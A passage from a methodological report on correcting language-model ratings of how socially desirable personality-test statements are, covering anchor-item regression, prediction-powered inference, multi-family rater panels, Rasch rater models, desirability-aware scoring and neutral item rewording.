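Disagreement between models is easier to interpret than agreement. If two models' ratings of a statement differ by two points, at least one of them is a point or more away from the human value, so that statement should be among the first sent to a human panel.

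## Correcting the ratings and limiting the bias

Human ratings of a few dozen statements can expose a model's errors and help correct its ratings of the others. A test builder can limit the remaining bias by choosing different raters, changing the scoring method, or rewriting the items so that desirability matters less.

### Anchor items

Anchor items are a subset of the pool that people rate as well as the model. The builder uses them to fit a regression that predicts human ratings from the model's ratings, then applies it to the items that only the model has rated. The simplest version is

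corrected rating = a + b × model rating

This removes differences in severity and corrects for a model that uses too much or too little of the scale. It doesn't improve desirability matching, because two statements with the same model rating also get the same corrected rating, whatever the values of a and b. The builder would choose the same pairs as before.

To improve the pairs, the regression needs content terms, which are variables that describe what each item is about. Suppose a model overrates kindness, so that kind statements get too high a rating and unkind ones too low a rating. A variable that only marks statements as being about agreeableness would miss this, because the two errors cancel out. The builder should instead code kind statements as 1, unkind ones as −1 and statements about other traits as 0. With invented numbers, the regression might then give

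corrected rating = 0.3 + 0.95 × model rating − 0.8 × kindness

The model rates both "Have a good word for everyone" and "Am not easily bothered by things" at about 8.1. After the correction, the kind statement is rated 7.2 and the calm one 8.0, so the builder should look for a different statement to pair with each.

The anchors should be a random sample within each trait and each direction of keying, and should cover the whole range of model ratings. Statements with published norms make poor anchors because the models may have seen those norms in training. If the builder also has people rate statements on which models disagree, those statements should be left out of the estimate of typical error size. It is also worth leaving about a fifth of the anchors out of the regression and using them to test whether the correction works.

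Fifty anchors spread evenly over five traits give ten per trait. If the typical error on a single statement is 0.9 points, as estimated for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the regression can estimate how far the model overrates one trait relative to the others with a standard error of about 0.3 points. The regression would probably detect an overrating of one point but could easily miss one of half a point. With so few anchors, the builder should use only a few content terms, or a regression that shrinks uncertain coefficients towards zero.

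Errors specific to single statements remain. If errors tied to traits made up a third of the error variance, removing them completely would lower the typical error from 0.9 to about 0.7 points and the typical gap in human ratings within a matched pair from 1.3 to about 1.0.

No published study appears to have tested content terms on desirability ratings. The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning, which also uses human ratings to adjust a model. In a case study by Conde and colleagues on the familiarity of English words, fine-tuning raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.8 to 0.9, which corresponds to about a quarter less error.

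Anchors are more useful for pools of thousands of items than for small pools, which people can rate in full at little cost. Britz and colleagues' participants gave roughly 800 adjective ratings an hour and were paid about $10 an hour. At that rate, having 30 people rate 50 anchors would cost under $20 in rewards, and all 98 statements in Okada and colleagues' pool would cost under $40. Even if statements took three times as long as adjectives, there would be little reason to correct a model's ratings of such a small pool instead of replacing them with human ratings.

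### Prediction-powered estimation

Sometimes a builder needs an average rather than ratings of single items, for example to find out how flattering an item pool is overall, or whether a model writes more flattering statements than people do. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, combines many model ratings with a few human ones for this purpose. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, the idea is to accept that the model is biased and use the human ratings to measure and subtract the bias:

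corrected mean = model's mean on the other items − (model's mean on the anchors − human mean on the anchors)

Suppose a model's ratings average 6.2 over a pool of 500 statements. On 50 other statements that people have also rated, the anchors, the model averages 6.4 and people average 5.9. The model rates the anchors half a point too high, so the corrected mean for the pool is 6.2 − 0.5 = 5.7.

The standard error has one part for each set of items:

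standard error = √(variance of model ratings / 500 + variance of the differences / 50)

where the differences are the model's rating minus the human rating of each anchor. If the model's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the differences have one of 1, the standard error is √(0.008 + 0.020), or 0.17. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5.4 to 6.0.

The 50 human ratings alone, with the same standard deviation of 2, would give a standard error of 0.28. People would have to rate 143 statements to reduce it to 0.17, so the model's ratings save almost two thirds of the human work. More model ratings would add little, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 0.14 from the anchors.

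*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for yes-or-no labels, the corrected mean is unbiased at any sample size, provided the anchors are a random sample of the same kind of items. A builder who has people rate only the suspicious-looking statements will overestimate the model's average error and correct too much.

A later version, PPI++, weights the model's ratings by how well they predict the human ones. In the example, the best weight is about 0.8, which gives a corrected mean of 5.74 and a slightly smaller standard error of 0.16. With few anchors, the weight is uncertain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) offers a way to stabilise it and free software that will not run with fewer than 15 human labels.

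Arawjo also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the correction is worthwhile if the squared correlation between model and human ratings is at least 0.4, and that the model is too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Desirability ratings, with a correlation of 0.95, have a squared correlation of 0.90, well above the first threshold. GPT-4o's ratings of how common a trait is barely reach that threshold, at 0.44. Its ratings of exam difficulty had an average correlation of 0.40 with students' results, or 0.16 when squared, which is below the second threshold, so a builder would do better to rely on the human data alone.

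Model ratings need correcting even when they agree closely with people's ratings. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests on uncorrected model scores produced too many false findings, and for many measures of agreement the risk was greatest when agreement with people was "almost perfect". One plausible reason is that a precise rater's scores have little noise, so even a small bias easily becomes statistically significant. For example, a model could correlate at 0.95 with people and still overrate kind statements by half a point. A test builder using its scores could then confidently conclude that the agreeableness items in a pool are more flattering than the rest, when people would see no difference.

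The saving may be smaller when models mark answers instead of rating items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that corrections of this kind can save at most half of the human labels if the judge is no more capable than the model it marks.

The method corrects averages but not individual ratings. Subtracting 0.5 from all 500 desirability ratings does not change the gap between any two statements. A statement that the model overrated by two points is still 1.5 points too high, and one that it rated correctly is now half a point too low. The method therefore cannot replace anchor calibration in matching, although both can use the same human ratings.

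### Raters from several families

Instead of correcting one model's ratings, a builder can average the ratings of several models in the hope that their errors cancel. The formula used earlier shows how far this can work, and it is easy to derive. Suppose *k* raters make errors with the same variance, *v*, and every pair of errors correlates at ρ. The variance of their average error is

v × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

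The average of *m* raters with unrelated errors would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

As *k* grows, this approaches 1 / ρ. Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between forecasting errors, though that figure is inflated because the forecasts share outcomes. At that correlation, three raters count as 1.18 independent raters, and no number of raters counts as more than 1.30.

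| Correlation between errors | 3 raters | 9 raters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (nine judges of sentence pairs) | 1.68 | 2.18 | 2.56 |
| 0.65 (résumé ratings) | 1.30 | 1.45 | 1.54 |
| 0.77 (forecasts) | 1.18 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 0.93 (rough estimate for desirability) | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.08 |

The figures in the top row come from Kohli, who had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, 100 people had also answered. The models' majority vote matched the most common human answer 72.0 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for the best single model. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving better models more weight, or estimating each model's error rates, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between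 the nine models' combined accuracy and the accuracy expected of independent judges.

Even unanimous agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right in 99.99 per cent of the cases where they all agreed.

Adding more models hardly helps. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same three collections and found that together they were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. The models estimated the spread of human answers as accurately as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the collection. The models were judging pairs of sentences rather than rating test items, but the results suggest that a panel of a dozen people would often be worth more than any number of models.

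A builder who uses several models should choose them for how their errors differ, not just for their accuracy. For panels of five and seven, Li and colleagues started with the most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd on their own, yet they raised the panel's effective size by 25 to 56 per cent on the researchers' measure of diversity, and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The gain came from removing strong models that duplicated one another. Finding such a panel requires human ratings, and the builder should test it on anchors that were not used to choose it.

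The ρ in the formula must be the correlation between the raters' errors, not between their ratings. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's desirability ratings, for example, would correlate at about 0.90 even if their errors were unrelated, as calculated earlier. Putting 0.90 into the formula would suggest that any number of such models is worth at most 1.1 raters, although averaging them would work well. *RoPoLL* (2026) puts average correlations of 0.49 and 0.71 between judges into the formula and finds upper limits of about 2.0 and 1.4 raters. If these correlations partly reflect judges agreeing because they are right, the true limits are higher. For repeated yes-or-no judgements, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this problem by calculating the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers.

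The builder can also exclude the examinee's own family from the raters. But if each examinee gets a questionnaire matched by the other families, the examinees take different tests and their scores are hard to compare. It is better to use raters from families that aren't taking the test. For a comparison of GPT, Gemini and Claude models, the raters could come from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The builder should also check whether any of those models was trained on the examinees' output.

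Excluding raters from the examinee's own model family removes errors peculiar to that family but leaves those that all families share. For desirability, the shared errors may be much larger, given how closely GPT-5 and Gemini agreed. But the extra ratings cost very little, and exclusion at least prevents a direct advantage for models in the same family as the rater.

### Rasch models with a rater term

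Models also differ in severity, which matters whenever different models rate different parts of a pool. A many-facet Rasch model handles this by adding a term for the rater. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied one to ratings of hate speech. They used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten survey questions, from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. The model predicts how readily a rater gives the higher of two neighbouring answers:

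log(probability of higher answer / probability of lower answer) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how much hatefulness the survey question requires, α is the rater's severity, and τ is the threshold between the two answers. Severity in this study means reluctance to call a comment hateful. For desirability ratings, θ would be the desirability of a statement and α the rater's reluctance to give high marks.

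Nine models from eight developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated up to 5,990 comments. Another 24 models rated only a reference set of 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. Sachdeva and Boudol first fitted the Rasch model to the nine models' ratings alone, which put the comments in nearly the same order as the human ratings did (rank correlation 0.916). They then fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimated only the models' severity and thresholds. All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they called comments hateful more readily.

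The first analysis could not have shown this. If we add 1 to every comment's hatefulness (θ) and every rater's severity (α), θ − α stays the same, and so do all the predicted ratings. The ratings therefore show only how severe the models are compared with one another. If all the models are too quick to see hatefulness, the comments appear more hateful. The method needs human anchors because fixing θ at human values prevents this shift.

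The same is true of errors that depend on content. If every rater scores kind statements one point too high, the Rasch model overestimates how desirable those statements are and still fits the ratings perfectly. Adding a term for how each rater treats each trait doesn't help, because without anchors that term can only measure how much more one rater favours kindness than another does.

Human anchors make such errors visible. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and survey question, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. All nine models were less severe than their overall severity predicted when rating whether a comment is hate speech, and they were generally more severe when rating dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The error depended on content and had the same direction across models from eight developers, though the models were rating comments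 rather than test items.

The analysis can also test the effect of conditions the builder controls. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly more severe, the four that scored lowest on a general index of capability. The reversal cut GPT-OSS 120B's odds of giving the more hateful of two answers by almost half. A builder could compare shuffled and unshuffled lists of statements in the same way.

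For item ratings, the method mainly serves to put marks from several models, or several versions of one model, on the same scale. The raters must have some items in common, and the builder needs specialised software and somebody who can interpret the output. The method doesn't remove errors that the models share unless people have also rated some of the items. When the same raters judge every statement, as in Okada and colleagues' study, the builder gains little from the method.

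### Desirability in the scoring model

The methods so far aim at better ratings. A builder can also leave the items as they are and allow for desirability when scoring the answers. In the choice formula used earlier, the constant c gives a statement the same advantage with every examinee. The builder can replace it with a term that depends on the examinee:

probability of choosing statement 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ − a₂θ₂ + g × (D₁ − D₂)))

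D₁ and D₂ are the desirability ratings of the two statements, and g is how strongly the examinee follows desirability. If an examinee's traits favour neither statement, the first is rated two points higher, and g is 0.5, the examinee chooses the first statement 73 per cent of the time. A scoring model that includes g can attribute this preference to desirability instead of giving the examinee a higher trait score.

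Tu, Shi and Zheng describe a more flexible version in the journal *Electronics*, called Social Desirability-aware Forced-Choice Diagnosis (SDFCD). A language model first rates the desirability of each statement on a continuous scale, replacing coarser expert ratings. A neural network then learns separate descriptions of each respondent's personality traits and tendency to answer desirably, and combines them to predict how the respondent ranks the statements in each group.

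The detailed results come from a summary by OwnYourAI, which sells AI services, so they deserve some caution. According to OwnYourAI's *LLM-Enhanced Modeling of Social Desirability-Aware Forced-Choice Personality Assessment*, ratings from DeepSeek-V3 correlated at 0.859 with those of human experts. When respondents faked, adding desirability raised predictive accuracy from 68.4 to 69.5 per cent for the best scoring model and by 3 to 4 percentage points for three others. Without the language model's ratings, accuracy dropped to 68.2 per cent, so the ratings seem to account for the gain, if such small differences are reliable.

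Trait scores from honest and faked answers correlated at 0.36 when the scoring model included desirability, up from 0.13 without it. Even with desirability included, the two sets of scores share only 13 per cent of their variation, so someone who fakes still gets a very different profile.

The approach has two further limits when the examinees are language models. An examinee that shares the rater's errors follows the ratings more closely, so the scoring model detects more of its flattery. By the regression formula given earlier, ratings that correlate at 0.859 with human values would reveal 95 per cent of the influence of desirability for an examinee with a λ of 0.8, but only 79 per cent for one with a λ of 0.2. The scores of the unrelated model would keep more of their inflation. (Noise in the experts' ratings may make this difference look larger than it is.)

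The method also can't repair pairs the builder matched on the same ratings. In Okada and colleagues' questionnaire, D₁ − D₂ averages 0.03 points, so the new term is almost zero for every examinee. The term becomes useful only with human or anchor-corrected ratings, which would show larger gaps, or with pairs the builder deliberately left unmatched.

A third difficulty is that a statement's desirability may depend on the statement it is paired with and on the test situation. He, Peng and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Faking modeling for forced choice measures in personality assessment*. They add faking to a Thurstonian model, based on a theory in which respondents may edit an honest answer before giving it. In simulations, the expanded model estimated both traits and item properties more precisely than the standard one. They report that with real Big Five data, it reduced or even eliminated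 the harm from faking.

Such methods need answers from many respondents, preferably under both honest and faking conditions, so they suit an established test better than a new one.

### Rewriting items to be neutral

The builder can also rewrite the items in neutral language, so that matching them requires less precise ratings. Bäckström and Björklund had psychology students do the rewriting. In *Automated Item Neutralization for Non-Cognitive Scales*, Wu and Yang (2025) used OpenAI's o3, which they call GPT-o3, to rewrite a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. They prompted it to act as an expert in psychological testing, keep the behaviour that each item describes, and remove evaluative language.

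The researchers collected responses from 203 people, who each received either the original or the neutral version. Removing incomplete responses left 100 for each version. Participants also completed a standard questionnaire that measures the tendency to give socially desirable answers.

| Trait | Consistency, original | Consistency, neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Agreeableness | 0.67 | 0.59 |
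| Conscientiousness | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Neuroticism | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Openness | 0.78 | 0.66 |

If the rewriting worked, answers to the neutral items should correlate less with the tendency to answer desirably. The correlation changed significantly for only six of the 50 items, weakening for five and strengthening for one. We would expect two or three significant changes by chance in 50 tests at the usual threshold, so the evidence of an improvement is modest. One change, for an extraversion item, was so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

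The item that got worse was "Insult people", which became "Sometimes say things that others might find rude". Wu and Yang suggest that mentioning other people's judgement reminds respondents of the social norm, while "sometimes" makes it easier to adjust the answer. Among the five that improved, "Am the life of the party" became "Often take an active role in group conversations". This is more neutral, but it also describes different behaviour, since someone who talks a lot in meetings may dislike parties.

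The five traits emerged in both versions, but the items related to them differently. A given score therefore doesn't mean the same thing on both, and a builder can't use the original questionnaire's norms for the neutral one.

Rewriting the items takes almost no effort. Checking the results takes more, because people have to rate the new wording and then answer the items. A model that overrates kindness may also misjudge when a kind statement has become neutral, so its ratings of its own rewrites aren't enough. The study's participants were people, so it doesn't show whether neutral wording reduces flattering answers from language models.

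### Choosing by purpose

For a test that people will take, the builder should use the model to narrow the pool and a human panel to make the final choice. The model can rate thousands of statements, with anchors to correct its errors, and the builder can keep the hundred most promising. The panel then rates all hundred, and the builder forms the pairs from its ratings. The model's remaining errors may exclude some good statements, but they can't create badly matched pairs.

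If a single model will take the test, the best method depends on the test's purpose. If the builder wants to make faking difficult for GPT-5, GPT-5's own uncorrected ratings may work best, as the earlier comparison of gaps showed for any examinee with a λ above one half. The builder needs human ratings to measure how far GPT-5 gives answers that people admire.

A comparison of several models needs ratings that favour none of them. Human ratings are the safest choice, although examinees with different values of λ will still have different gaps. If human ratings of the whole pool are too expensive, the next best option is anchor-corrected ratings from model families outside the comparison. The builder should run the diagnostic checks in the previous section before interpreting any difference between models.

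A simple sensitivity check can show whether a result depends on rating errors, without collecting new answers. The builder uses human or corrected ratings to find the worst-matched pairs, removes them, and recalculates the scores. Because any shorter test gives noisier scores, the builder should also remove the same number of pairs at random, many times, and recalculate the scores each time. If GPT-5 scores above Claude Opus 4.5 on agreeableness after nearly all the random removals but not after removing the worst pairs, its higher score depends on errors in the ratings.

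Okada and colleagues complain that studies of language models often publish personality profiles without measuring how much socially desirable responding affects them or comparing it with human levels. Reporting in the wider field is no better. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16 per cent of more than 400 benchmark papers gave any statistics. For a test that uses model ratings, readers need the following information, in addition to the model versions, dates, prompts and settings:

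- which model families supplied the ratings, which took the test, and any known training of one on another's output;
- how the builder chose the anchors, and how many people of what background rated them;
- the correlation with human ratings among flattering statements and among unflattering ones, as well as overall;
- the average and largest desirability gaps within pairs by human or corrected ratings, and not only by the ratings used for matching;
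- the examinees' scores before and after any correction, with the results of the sensitivity check.

Publishing the human ratings lets other researchers repeat the correction, but the ratings may then end up in the training data of later models. A test builder can publish the ratings for some anchor items and keep the rest private to check future raters.
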